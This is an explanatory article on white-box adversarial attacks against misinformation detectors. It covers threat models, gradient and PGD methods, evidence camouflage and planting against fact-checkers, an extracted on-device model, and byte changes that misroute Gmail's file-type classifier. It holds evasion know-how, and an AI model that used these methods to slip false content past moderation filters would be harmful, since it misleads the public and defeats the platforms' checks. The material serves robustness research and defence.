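# White-box adversarial attacks on misinformation detectors and what they show about robustness

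## Misinformation detectors and the small changes that fool them

A misinformation detector is a classifier that scores content, such as a news article, a post or a picture, as credible or non-credible. Large platforms use these classifiers either to filter content before human moderators judge it or to act on it automatically (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023, *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*). An adversarial attack makes a small change to an item that flips the detector's verdict but leaves the item as false as it was. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's architecture and its parameters, the numbers set during training, and uses them to calculate which change will work. Researchers run these attacks mainly to test how small a change can fool a detector.

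### What detectors take as input, and how engineers build them

Some detectors classify articles by writing style alone. Przybyła and colleagues trained several for BODEGA, their benchmark of attacks on credibility classifiers, using 60,235 news articles labelled by the political bias of their outlet. Such detectors rely on phrasing typical of one type of outlet or the other and cannot check facts. The cues can be even shallower. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake-news corpus, traced the evidence for "real" to newswire house style and the evidence for "fake" to web-publishing habits such as embedded media and image credits.

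A fact-checking detector takes a claim and some evidence and predicts whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim. One example in BODEGA pairs the claim that David Bowie only sold records in Jamaica with an encyclopaedia passage stating that he sold an estimated 140 million worldwide. Rumour detectors take a post and its replies, joined into one long text, so anyone who can reply can alter part of the input. Image detectors take pixels as input. Some look for traces of an image generator, and others look for a mismatch between a picture and its caption.

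In 2026 many text detectors are still fine-tuned encoders. An encoder is a language model of modest size, such as BERT or RoBERTa, that turns a text into a list of numbers. Engineers train it further on labelled examples so that a final layer maps those numbers to a score. Newer designs use large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how engineers use them. An LLM may enrich the input of another detector, or give the verdict itself, with or without fine-tuning. It may also run a longer procedure that retrieves documents, calls tools and passes results between several agents. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026), for instance, describes a detector in which an agent selects the evidence for each verdict.

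Encoders are still in use. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) sorted 900 Reddit comments into those that spread a false claim, those that corrected it and the rest. A fine-tuned RoBERTa reached a macro-F1 of 0.62, while the best LLM working from a prompt alone, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.50. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly with the share of items needing a flag that received one; macro-F1 is its average over the classes.) The task was to classify replies to misinformation, not the false claims themselves, and none of the three commercial models was its maker's largest, so the result is weak evidence about the best detector that could be built today. It does give engineers a reason to keep small encoders, and anyone with a copy of one can compute its gradients.

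### From a score to a verdict

A toy detector might describe a post by two numbers, $x_1$ for how loaded its wording is and $x_2$ for how well sourced it is, and compute $z = 2x_1 - x_2$. The function $s = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps $z$ to a **score** between 0 and 1, where a high score means non-credible. A post with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.6$ has $z = 1.4$ and a score of 0.80. The detector flags posts that score above a **threshold**, so it would flag this one at the usual threshold of 0.5 but pass it at 0.9.

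The **loss** measures how wrong a score is, given the correct label. For a false post, a common choice is $-\ln s$, which is 0.22 at a score of 0.80 and 2.30 at a score of 0.10. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. The attacker chooses the direction of the change using the **gradient**, which lists how fast the loss changes as each number in the input increases. For the toy post, the gradient is −0.40 for $x_1$ and +0.20 for $x_2$. Toning down the wording by 0.1 therefore raises the loss by about 0.04, twice as much as improving the sourcing by 0.1 would. A real detector's gradient has far more entries, but an attacker uses it the same way.

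A detector's **true positive rate** is the share of false items in a collection that it flags, and its **false positive rate** is the share of true items that it flags by mistake. *Fake News Detection via NLP is Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks* (Zhou, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reports both rates for Fakebox, a fake-news detector of the time, before any attack. Fakebox scored articles from 0 to 100, with high scores for credible writing. It labelled articles below 40 "biased", those above 60 "impartial", and those in between "unsure". Leaving out the unsure cases, it flagged 2,184 of 2,721 fake articles, a true positive rate of 80.26%, and 1,477 of 2,636 real ones, a false positive rate of 56.03%.

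The true positive rate and the false positive rate both change with the threshold. The **AUC**, the area under the curve that plots the first against the second, does not depend on any one threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn false item scores higher than a randomly drawn true one. Suppose two false items score 0.45 and 0.40 and two true ones score 0.30 and 0.10. Every false item outranks every true one, so the AUC is a perfect 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector flags nothing. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* reports a similar real case, in which the AUC stayed high on topics absent from training while F1 at the deployed threshold fell sharply. An attacker has to get a false item's score below the deployed threshold, so a high AUC gives little assurance that the detector will resist attack.

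### What counts as an adversarial example

Write $x$ for an item, $y$ for its correct label and $f(x)$ for the detector's verdict, and suppose the verdict is right, so that $f(x) = y$. An adversarial example is a changed item $x'$ for which

$$f(x') \neq f(x), \quad \text{while the correct label of } x' \text{ is still } y.$$

Most of the difficulty comes from the second condition, because without it an attacker could get past the detector by replacing the false post with a true one.

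Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term for image classifiers and stated the search as an optimisation problem. Over all changes $r$ to the pixel values,

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l \ \text{ and } \ x+r \in [0,1]^m.$$

Here $l$ is the wrong label that the attacker wants, $m$ is the number of pixel values, and $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For example, changing one pixel by 0.03 and another by 0.04 gives 0.05. The last constraint keeps the result a valid picture. Keeping $r$ small is a proxy for keeping the correct label the same. This is a fair assumption for pictures when nobody can see the difference, but a poor one for text, where inserting a single "not" can reverse a claim. Studies of text therefore need other measures of similarity.

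Przybyła and colleagues give an example from propaganda recognition. The sentence begins "Despite the hysteria of the left" and claims that the Trump administration is plainly firm with Russia. The dataset labels it "propaganda", and the target detector gave it the same label with 94.76% certainty. The detector was a BiLSTM, a small neural network that processes a sentence both forwards and backwards. The attack program, BERT-ATTACK, masks words to find which ones the score depends on, then uses BERT to find replacements that fit the context. After 26 variants, it produced a version that changed only "Despite" to "Given". The BiLSTM labelled this version "no propaganda", with 54.65% certainty.

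The probability of "propaganda" fell from 0.95 to 0.45, just under the threshold, and the loss rose from 0.05 to 0.79. The swap changes the meaning slightly, since "despite" concedes a point and "given" offers a reason. But the jab about hysteria, which is presumably why the sentence was labeled propaganda, is still there, so it is reasonable to treat that label as still correct. BERT-ATTACK used only the detector's scores and no gradient, so it needed less access than a white-box attacker has.

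### Which error the attacker wants

In the general literature an untargeted attack counts any wrong output as a success, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one; Alsmadi, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, define the terms this way. For a detector with two labels the distinction nearly vanishes, because there is only one wrong label to produce. Przybyła and colleagues give "targeted" a meaning that suits misinformation better. Their targeted attacks start only from non-credible items that the detector first classified correctly, so every success is a falsehood that now passes. Their untargeted attacks count any flip at all. If the detector had wrongly passed a false post and the change got the post flagged, that would count too, though it would be no use to the person who wrote it. (Biggio and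 Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, use the word in yet another sense, for attacks on a given user or service as opposed to any user.)

The choice between untargeted and targeted attacks affects the results. BODEGA scores attacks from 0 to 1, with high scores for those that flip the detector's decision while keeping the text close to the original. Against BERT, the best score on fact checking was higher for untargeted attacks (0.53) than for targeted ones (0.41), but on rumour detection it was lower (0.20 versus 0.39).

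An attacker may also want the opposite error, a true item flagged as false, perhaps to bury a rival's report. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), a study of spam filters, rules this out by assuming that the adversary can alter only malicious items. That assumption is less safe for a detector that takes replies as input, because someone who cannot edit a true post can still reply to it. Any count of such attacks should be reported with the detector's ordinary false positive rate, since some true items are flagged without an attack. Fakebox flagged nearly half of the true articles this way, even when the total included the cases it was unsure about.

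### Accuracy, new topics and attacks

Accuracy is an average over items as they occur, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst version of each item that an attacker could produce with a small change. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes these changes as "small but intentionally worst-case". They can reduce accuracy far more than random changes do. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pictures of handwritten digits, the pictures became hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

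A more accurate detector may be easier to attack. The table gives results from BODEGA's fact-checking task. Gemma is a family of open LLMs from Google, and a higher attack score means a more vulnerable detector.

| Target detector | F1 without attack | Best targeted attack (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| BERT | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 0.97 | 0.52 |

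BERT is more accurate and more robust than the BiLSTM, but Gemma is less robust than BERT despite being more accurate. Przybyła and colleagues don't explain this pattern, and it may not hold for today's LLMs, since the models date from 2024 or earlier. Still, it shows that evaluators can't rely on accuracy as a measure of robustness.

Detectors can also fail on new topics when nobody is manipulating the content. *Nip Rumors in the Bud* (2026) describes how detectors of fake-news videos fail on breaking events when their training videos covered older ones. LLMs' accuracy also varies by subject. In *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash were both more accurate on AI and technology than on COVID-19 and public health. Researchers test robustness to new topics by keeping part of the data out of training; *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* left out each of three datasets in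 turn. The results depend on which data they hold out. In the corpus that *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* audited, separating training and test articles by topic hurt performance, but separating them by date had almost no effect.

*MANTIS* (2026) rewrote Chinese news items to change their style, their emotion or the manner of their dissemination, and the macro-F1 of four prompted LLMs fell from 69.45% to between 45.71% and 51.94%. This is a large drop, and these detectors are much more recent than BODEGA's. But the figures are averages for each kind of rewriting, whereas an adversarial test looks for the rewriting of each item that most harms detection.

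Adversarial changes differ from ordinary drift in the data because they depend on the detector. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that methods for handling drift let the data change over time, but not in response to the classifier. A new topic, for example, appears regardless of which detector is in use. Retraining on recent news helps with new topics, but an adversary can then design new changes to fool the retrained detector.

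In 2004 the adversaries were spammers, who inserted words typical of honest mail and broke up telltale words with punctuation. Dalvi and colleagues computed the minimum changes needed to get a message past a naive Bayes filter, a simple classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature of a message. Biggio and Roli date the field from this work and complain that many later papers date it from the discovery of the same weakness in deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues made that discovery in December 2013, when they got AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, to label randomly chosen pictures as ostriches after changes that were hard to see. Tests on fake news followed in 2019. *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (2019) tested systems that check claims against evidence, and Zhou and colleagues hand-edited real articles that the detector Fakebox had rated impartial.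 Replacing "Walmart" with "Apple" throughout one article lowered its score by only 0.0073 on a scale from 0 to 1, and swapping the subject and object of a sentence, so that the gangster shoots the policeman, did not change the score at all. These edits reverse the formal definition of an adversarial example, because they change the correct label from true to false while the verdict stays the same. They show that the detector is insensitive to facts, whereas an adversarial example in the strict sense shows that a detector depends on details irrelevant to the correct label.

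## What a white-box attacker knows and can change

To get the "Despite" sentence past its target detector, BERT-ATTACK needed the detector's scores and the freedom to edit any word. Another attacker might have a complete copy of a detector but only be able to reply to the post being checked. A **threat model** is the set of assumptions an evaluator makes about the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows about the detector, and which parts of the input the attacker can change.

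The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the subject in much the same way in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). It sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen, then by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Getting a false post past a deployed detector is an evasion attack. It falls under the goal of "integrity violation", in which the attacker wants the system to produce a wrong output of the attacker's choosing. Two of the six capabilities NIST lists matter for evasion. They are control over the data that the deployed model receives and query access, which is the ability to submit items and see the detector's outputs. The other four concern tampering with the training data, the model or its code. Queries give the attacker information about the detector, so it is simpler to treat query access as a form of knowledge.

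### From full parameters to no outputs at all

The table sets out the levels of knowledge, with NIST's terms beside them.

| The attacker has | Level | NIST's term | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and parameters | White-box | White-box | Exact gradients without any queries |
| Type of architecture, base model or training data | Grey-box | Grey-box | Building a surrogate model |
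| A score for each submitted item | Grey-box | Black-box, score-based | Estimating gradients from changes in the score |
| Only a verdict for each submitted item | Black-box | Black-box, decision-based | Searching for the point where the verdict flips |
| No outputs | Black-box | Black-box | Guessing, or reusing adversarial examples made on another model |

The toy detector from the previous section, with $z = 2x_1 - x_2$, shows how much these differences matter. For a false post with score $s$, the gradient of the loss is

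$$\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1}, \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_2}\right) = -(1-s)\,(2, -1).$$

A white-box attacker can calculate the slopes of the loss, −0.40 and +0.20, from $s = 0.80$ without submitting anything. An attacker who sees only scores has to estimate them by submitting altered posts. Lowering $x_1$ by 0.1 reduces the score from 0.80 to 0.77 and raises the loss from 0.22 to 0.26, which gives an estimate of about −0.43 for the first slope. The second slope takes only one more query, but a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and NIST accordingly calls reducing the number of queries the main challenge for attacks of this kind. An attacker who sees only verdicts learns even less from each query. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags the post at $x_1 = 1$ and at $x_1 = 0.9$, and the verdict does not change until $x_1$ falls to 0.3.

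An attacker who has a trained model's parameters does not need the training data, because the data do not appear in the formula for the gradient. This is a good reason to define white-box access by architecture and parameters alone. NIST is not quite consistent about whether white-box access includes the training data. Its general definition of a white-box attacker includes knowledge of the data, and it classifies someone who knows the parameters but not the data as a grey-box attacker. However, its section on white-box evasion requires only the architecture and parameters.

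Research papers use the terms "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" even more loosely. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) collects definitions from papers at the leading security conferences. Shan and colleagues call their attacker white-box, with direct access to the model and its parameters but not to its training data. Hui and colleagues describe nearly the same attacker, who knows almost everything except the training data, as grey-box. Suya and colleagues call their attacker black-box, although it already has models trained for the same task as the target. Readers comparing results therefore need to check what each study's attacker knew and could access, rather than rely on the label.

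A threat model can also combine these levels. In BODEGA, Przybyła and colleagues give the attacker the scores, a general description of the architecture (such as "a BERT encoder followed by a dense layer") and the training data, but not the model's parameters.

### Control over the input

Suppose that an item $x$ consists of a part $x_C$ that the attacker can change and a part $x_R$ that stays as it is. The attacker's problem is then

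$$\max_{x'_C} \; L\big(f(x'_C, x_R),\, y\big) \quad \text{with } x'_C \text{ among the allowed changes}$$

where $L$ is the loss and $y$ the correct label. Control determines which $x'_C$ are available. Knowledge determines how quickly the attacker can find a good one. More of the first does not bring more of the second, or the other way round.

In the toy detector, an attacker with full knowledge can fail where one with almost none succeeds, because they can change different features. Let both $x_1$ (loaded wording) and $x_2$ (sourcing) run from 0 to 1, and take the post with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.6$. Suppose a reader knows the detector's parameters but can only post replies with links, which improve the sourcing. The most this reader can do is raise $x_2$ to 1, which gives $z = 1$ and a score of 0.73, so the detector still flags the post. The person who wrote the post knows only the detector's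 verdicts, but can tone down the wording until $x_1$ is below 0.3 and the post passes.

Published studies also vary what the attacker knows separately from what it can change. Przybyła and colleagues describe a 2020 attack by Le and colleagues that leaves the main text alone and appends an adversarial comment below it. The main version was white-box. In another version, the attackers had no access to the parameters and trained a surrogate classifier on the original training data, but they could still only add a comment. In BODEGA, the attacker has more control and may edit the evidence as well as the claim, and every reply as well as the rumour. Przybyła and colleagues justify this by pointing out that users write all of this material, so an attacker can influence it to some degree. That is fair for a coordinated group that posts the replies itself, but someone who starts a rumour usually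 can't rewrite strangers' replies.

Changing an item also differs from changing the numbers a detector computes from it. *SpacePhish* (2022), a study of attacks on phishing detectors, points out that attackers ordinarily change the web page itself. If an evaluator alters the computed numbers directly, the result may not correspond to any page that someone could build. Only an attacker who has gained access to the system that processes the data can make such changes. The same holds for text detectors, because a person writing a post chooses its words and the detector's own software turns them into numbers.

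### Manipulating the evidence behind a verdict

An attacker can leave the claim untouched and alter the evidence when the target is a fact-checking detector, an option that style-based detectors don't offer. *Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2023) is the most systematic study of this. It used FEVER, a collection of more than 185,000 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia. The target system, KGAT, has a retriever that ranks Wikipedia sentences by relevance to the claim and keeps the top five, and a verifier that decides whether those five support the claim, refute it or leave it open. Without an attack, KGAT correctly classified 89.0% of the supported claims and 71.2% of the refuted ones.

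The attacker in the paper aims either to camouflage evidence or to plant it. Camouflage hides the sentence that would show whether a claim is true. For example, one claim says that Yoo Jae Suk hosts the show *Weekly Idol*, but Wikipedia names the hosts as the comedian Jeong Hyeong-don and the rapper Defconn. A camouflaged version of the evidence reads "The show has a comedian and a rapper as hosts", which is true but no longer contradicts the claim. Another form of camouflage replaces letters with look-alikes, so the sentence looks the same to a person but the software reads different characters. In planting, the attacker adds sentences that support the false claim, such as one saying that Yoo Jae Suk is the host.

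Abdelnabi and Fritz also varied the attacker's control over the evidence. An attacker with "replace" control can overwrite existing evidence, while one with "add" control can only put new sentences beside it, for example by creating a page. Each attack changed or added at most five sentences. The table gives the system's accuracy after each attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Claims tested | No attack | Replace | Add |
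|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | Supported | 89.0% | 39.7% | 88.3% |
| Paraphrase that omits the key fact | Supported | 89.0% | 51.0% | 88.8% |
| Rewriting to agree with the claim | Refuted | 71.2% | 49.2% | 51.2% |

Camouflage doesn't help an attacker who can only add text, because the retriever can still find the original sentence. Planting remains almost as effective under this restriction. In one test, a single planted sentence reduced accuracy on refuted claims to 44%.

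The attacker's knowledge mattered far less than the power to replace evidence. The best-informed attacker in the study had an exact copy of the retriever and all of the training data, but no copy of the verifier. With the look-alike letters and "replace" control, this attacker reduced accuracy on supported claims to 39.6%. When Abdelnabi and Fritz instead gave the attacker a retriever of the same design trained from a different random start, accuracy fell to 40.6%. With a retriever of an older and weaker design, it fell to 43.1%. Attackers with a tenth of the training data came within about 3.5 percentage points of those with all of it. Losing the exact copy of the retriever weakened the attack by 1 to 3.5 points, compared with almost 49 points for losing the power to replace evidence.

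This comparison may understate the value of knowledge, because the attacks used the copied retriever only for its ranking scores and computed no gradients through the target verifier. The study therefore doesn't show what a full white-box attacker would have gained. The comparison also makes control look stronger than it would be in practice, because FEVER has one source and few relevant sentences for most claims. As Abdelnabi and Fritz acknowledge, a fact-checking system that drew on several independent sources would force the attacker to get into more than one of them.

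Some successful attacks also may not have caused the detector to make an error. If the attacker removes the decisive fact from the evidence, "not enough information" is the right answer for what remains. Replacing letters with look-alikes is a cleaner test, since a person reading the altered sentence would still reach the original verdict.

The attacks above help false claims pass. Abdelnabi and Fritz also tried to get true claims refuted, which takes evidence for a rival claim, but this worked less well. They wrote counterclaims by hand for 150 supported claims and had a language model generate evidence for the counterclaims. For the true claim that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food*, three planted sentences credited Columbia Pictures instead, and all three were among the five that the verifier received. The verifier still classified the claim as supported, though the probability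 fell from 0.96 to 0.86. Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that it relies on any agreement with the claim and gives little weight to contradictions. If they are right, the flaw that helps false claims pass also makes true claims harder to attack.

### Cases that fall between the levels

**A public base model with private fine-tuning.** Many detectors start from an encoder that anyone can download. An attacker who has the encoder lacks the detector's final layer, and fine-tuning usually changes the encoder's own parameters as well. This is grey-box access, but it can come close to white-box. Suppose the engineers left the encoder as it was and trained only the final layer. Then

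$$z = w \cdot h(x) + b, \qquad \nabla_x z = J(x)^{\top} w,$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of numbers that the public encoder produces, $J(x)$ records how fast each of them changes with the input, and $w$ and $b$ are the private parameters. The attacker can compute everything except $w$ and $b$. Exact scores would supply the rest, at least on paper. Since $\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = w \cdot h(x) + b$, each score gives one linear equation in the unknowns, and an encoder with 768 outputs leaves 769 of them. An attacker with the base model alone or the scores alone would be stuck at an approximation, while one with both could recover the detector. The calculation fails if fine-tuning has changed the encoder, or if the service rounds its scores heavily.

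An attacker who knows the training data still doesn't have the model's parameters, because training runs from different random starts produce different parameters. The attacker can, however, train a surrogate and, as Przybyła and colleagues note, query it as often as necessary without the operator noticing. This is grey-box access by definition. In Abdelnabi and Fritz's experiment, this access was nearly as good as having an exact copy of the retriever, though that may not hold for other attacks.

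Some classifiers run on the user's phone rather than on a company's servers. Apple (2021) described one in its Messages app that warns children about sexually explicit pictures. The best-known case of a model being extracted from a device involves a related system, NeuralHash, which Apple had developed to recognise known images of child sexual abuse. NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn a picture into a short code, which a matching system can compare with a list of codes, so it is not a classifier in the ordinary sense. According to AppleInsider's *Outdated Apple CSAM detection algorithm harvested from iOS 14.3*, a Reddit user found a version among the hidden functions of the iPhone's operating system and rebuilt it as a working model. On 18 August 2021, *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier, 2021) reported the first collision, two different images with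 the same code.

Anyone who had the rebuilt model had white-box access to that version. AppleInsider reports Apple's reply that the version was out of date and that Apple would not use it. The extracted model was therefore a surrogate, perhaps a very close one, for the version Apple did intend to use. Apple also said, according to Roboflow's *Artificially Created NeuralHash Collisions*, that a separate network on its servers would check every match before a person saw it, which would make an attack harder. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* concluded that the collision was unsurprising and changed little, while Schneier took it as confirmation that Apple had never properly considered how people would attack the system as a whole. However serious the collision was, the extraction shows that hiding a model in an operating system doesn't keep it private.

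If leaked weights match those of the detector in service, the attacker has white-box access until the operator retrains it. After that, the leaked model is only a surrogate for the updated detector. Przybyła and colleagues expect platforms to update misinformation detectors often to keep up with current topics, so a leak might quickly become much less useful, depending on how much each update changes the parameters.

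**Full access to one component.** The clearest example comes from Gmail's malware defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. Gmail uses it to decide which specialised scanner should examine an attachment. Google had published Magika's code and parameters, and Nasr and colleagues guessed that Gmail ran the same version. With Google's permission, they sent test files through Gmail and found that it behaved the same way. The parameters turned out to be identical. By changing 13 bytes of a file, they could make Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases, so that the file went to a scanner not built for it.

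These attackers had white-box access to the component that routes files but not to the scanners behind it. They had the exact gradients they needed without knowing the whole system, so it is better to state the access for each component than to call the attack "white-box" or "black-box". A platform that used a public model to choose which posts to send to a private fact-checking system would be in the same position, because a false post that never reached the fact-checker would not have to fool it. Access can also change. Google has since deployed a defence by Nasr and colleagues that relies on the operator keeping a small set of secrets, which returns the attacker to black-box access.

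### How realistic is white-box access?

Przybyła and colleagues chose a grey-box attacker for BODEGA because they argue that neither white-box nor black-box access is realistic for a filter on a social network. Platforms do not usually publish their models, so white-box access is too strong an assumption. But an attacker still knows more than the black-box setting allows, because some information about a model always gets out and most engineers adopt a design once it becomes popular in language processing. An attacker who guesses "a fine-tuned encoder" has a good chance of being right.

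*CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) argues that even that attacker has more access than is realistic, because people attacking real misinformation detectors see only a true-or-false decision, not a score. Commercial services also limit the number of queries and charge for each one, which rules out methods that try thousands of variants. The paper's own attacker uses only the decisions and needs about ten queries per claim.

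The disagreement is partly about which detector one has in mind. A detector that people can query directly can return a score, as Fakebox did. A platform has no reason to show its internal filter's scores to the people being filtered, and it may not even show them a clear decision. Apruzzese and colleagues call some systems "invisible" to attackers, who get no usable feedback and may not know that machine learning is involved. Their example is Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers and mixes machine learning with other methods. They say that its first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries, and that its output is not immediate. Ten clean verdicts per claim would be a lot of information for someone attacking a filter like this.

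Attackers sometimes do have the parameters of a model in service. The released version of Magika, which identifies file types, was the same as the one in service, though this is not evidence of how often platforms run misinformation detectors with public weights. Abdelnabi and Fritz point out that the level of access depends on whether a developer releases a classifier or only offers it through a web interface. An operator who runs an open-weight moderation model unchanged gives every attacker white-box access to that component. If the operator fine-tunes it privately first, attackers have only the public base model.

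Attackers who have white-box access do not necessarily use it. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers mostly use simple tactics, and they looked for exceptions. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, they found no case that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined web pages that had left a security company's phishing detector uncertain. Their slides give 9,000 such pages for July 2022, while NIST's account of the study gives 4,600. They identified 100 of the pages as adversarial. The attackers behind these pages had cropped, masked or blurred images, and the study found no sign that any of them had optimised anything.

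This is decent evidence about phishing, but the sample contained only pages on which the detector was unsure. It would have missed any attack that made the detector confidently wrong, which a white-box attacker can aim for. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may be computing gradients without anyone being able to prove it yet. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for systems that detect network intrusions, but it cites the same group for the lack of real cases, so it adds little independent support. All of these cases come from computer security, so it is only a reasonable guess that people who spread misinformation behave the same way.

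The stronger argument is about cost. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit. The team in third place needed 608 and was the first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing and used no adversarial machine learning. If blurring a logo works, an attacker has no reason to compute a gradient, even with the parameters at hand. (NIST, for its part, calls the white-box assumptions "very strong" and says that the main reason for making them is to test systems against the worst case.)

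Nasr and colleagues accept this argument but describe their Gmail attack as an exception. Hiding malicious behaviour from a specialised scanner is laborious. It was easier to change a few bytes so that the file went to the wrong scanner, because the parameters were public and standard gradient methods applied to them.

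## Gradient attacks on detectors of synthetic images

A digital colour picture stores three numbers for each pixel, and an attacker can change any of them slightly without changing what the picture shows. The attacker can therefore follow the gradient directly and still end up with a picture. Words have no in-between values, so attacks on text have to search among whole replacements. This makes white-box attacks easiest to understand on images.

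The detectors in this section score images by how likely they are to be synthetic, which is what "fake" means here. Not every synthetic image is misinformation, but the correct label is easy to determine because slightly changing the pixels of a generated image does not make it a photograph.

### Two ways to pose the search

Let $x$ be a fake picture, $r$ the change to it and $s(x)$ the detector's score, with high scores for "fake". Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, use two versions of the attacker's problem. One looks for the smallest change that brings the score below the threshold $\tau$:

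$$\min_r \|r\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x+r) < \tau.$$

The other sets a limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the change and lowers the score as far as that limit allows:

$$\min_r \; s(x+r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|r\|_p \le \epsilon.$$

The choice of $p$ determines how we measure the size of $r$. Besides $\|r\|_2$, which Szegedy and colleagues used in their smallest-change formula, the common choices are $\|r\|_0$, which counts the numbers that change, and $\|r\|_\infty$, the largest change to any single number. Later studies of these detectors mostly use $\|r\|_\infty$ and write the limit as a fraction of 255, because image files usually store each number as one of 256 levels. A limit of 8/255 lets each number change by up to eight levels.

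Gradient descent, which reduces a function in small steps, is poorly suited to enforcing a condition like $s(x+r) < \tau$, so Carlini and Farid instead minimised $\|r\|_2 + c\,s(x+r)$. The change $r$ fails to fool the detector if $c$ is too small and is larger than necessary if $c$ is too large. To approximate the smallest $c$ that works, they started with a range from 0 to about 100, ran 1,000 steps with $c$ at the midpoint, and repeated this on the lower half of the range if the attack succeeded or the upper half if it failed.

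Whether an attack stops at the detector's threshold or has a fixed size affects which metrics are meaningful. Suppose the threshold flags 5% of real images and an attack stops as soon as each fake's score drops just below it. Every fake now passes, but each still scores higher than about 95% of the real images, so the AUC is about 0.95. A fixed-size attack keeps lowering the score after crossing the threshold, so its effect also appears in the AUC.

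### One gradient step on three pixels

A toy detector takes three grey pixels as input, each between 0 and 1, and computes $z = 4x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - 2.1$. It flags a picture as fake when $z$ is above 0, which corresponds to a score above 0.5. A fake with pixels (0.60, 0.30, 0.50) has $z = 0.2$ and a score of 0.55, so the detector flags it.

The gradient of the score is (0.99, −0.50, 0.25). To lower the score, the attacker darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second. With a limit of 0.03 per pixel, the score falls most if all three move by the full 0.03, whatever the size of their slopes. The new pixels are (0.57, 0.33, 0.47), which gives $z = -0.01$ and a score just under 0.5, so the detector classifies the fake image as real.

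The change with the smallest $\|r\|_2$ moves each pixel in proportion to its weight, by about −0.038, +0.019 and −0.010. It reaches the threshold with an $\|r\|_2$ of 0.044, compared with 0.052 for the equal steps of 0.03, even though the first pixel moves further than 0.03.

The attacker's task is easier on a full-size picture than in the three-pixel example, because there are many more values to change. A 224-by-224 colour picture has 150,528 of them. Even if the weights averaged only 0.001 in size, moving each value by one level in the right direction would shift $z$ by 0.59, nearly three times the shift the toy attack needed.

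One step is optimal for the toy detector because its weights are the same everywhere. In a neural network the slopes change as the picture changes, so attackers usually take many small steps and recompute the gradient each time. This method is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t))\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ pulls any number that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to that limit.

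### Carlini and Farid's experiments

Carlini and Farid mainly targeted a detector that Wang and colleagues published in 2020. It was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes small filters across an image, and was trained on 720,000 pictures, half of them real and half from the image generator ProGAN. Unusually, it also recognised pictures from ten generators absent from its training data. Carlini and Farid ran their white-box attacks on 10,000 of its fake test pictures, chosen at random. Before any attack, the detector's AUC was 0.95 according to the abstract and slightly higher in the separate experiments.

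| Attack | What the attacker changes | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-bit flips | Every pixel, by at most one level, separately for each picture | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| Patch | A square covering 1% of the picture, the same for all pictures | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Latent-space pattern | One setting inside the generator, the same for all pictures | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| No access to the target | Lowest-bit flips computed on another detector | 0.96 | 0.22 |

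An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. At an AUC of 0.0005, the detector rates the real image as more likely to be synthetic in all but one of every 2,000 pairs of real and synthetic images.

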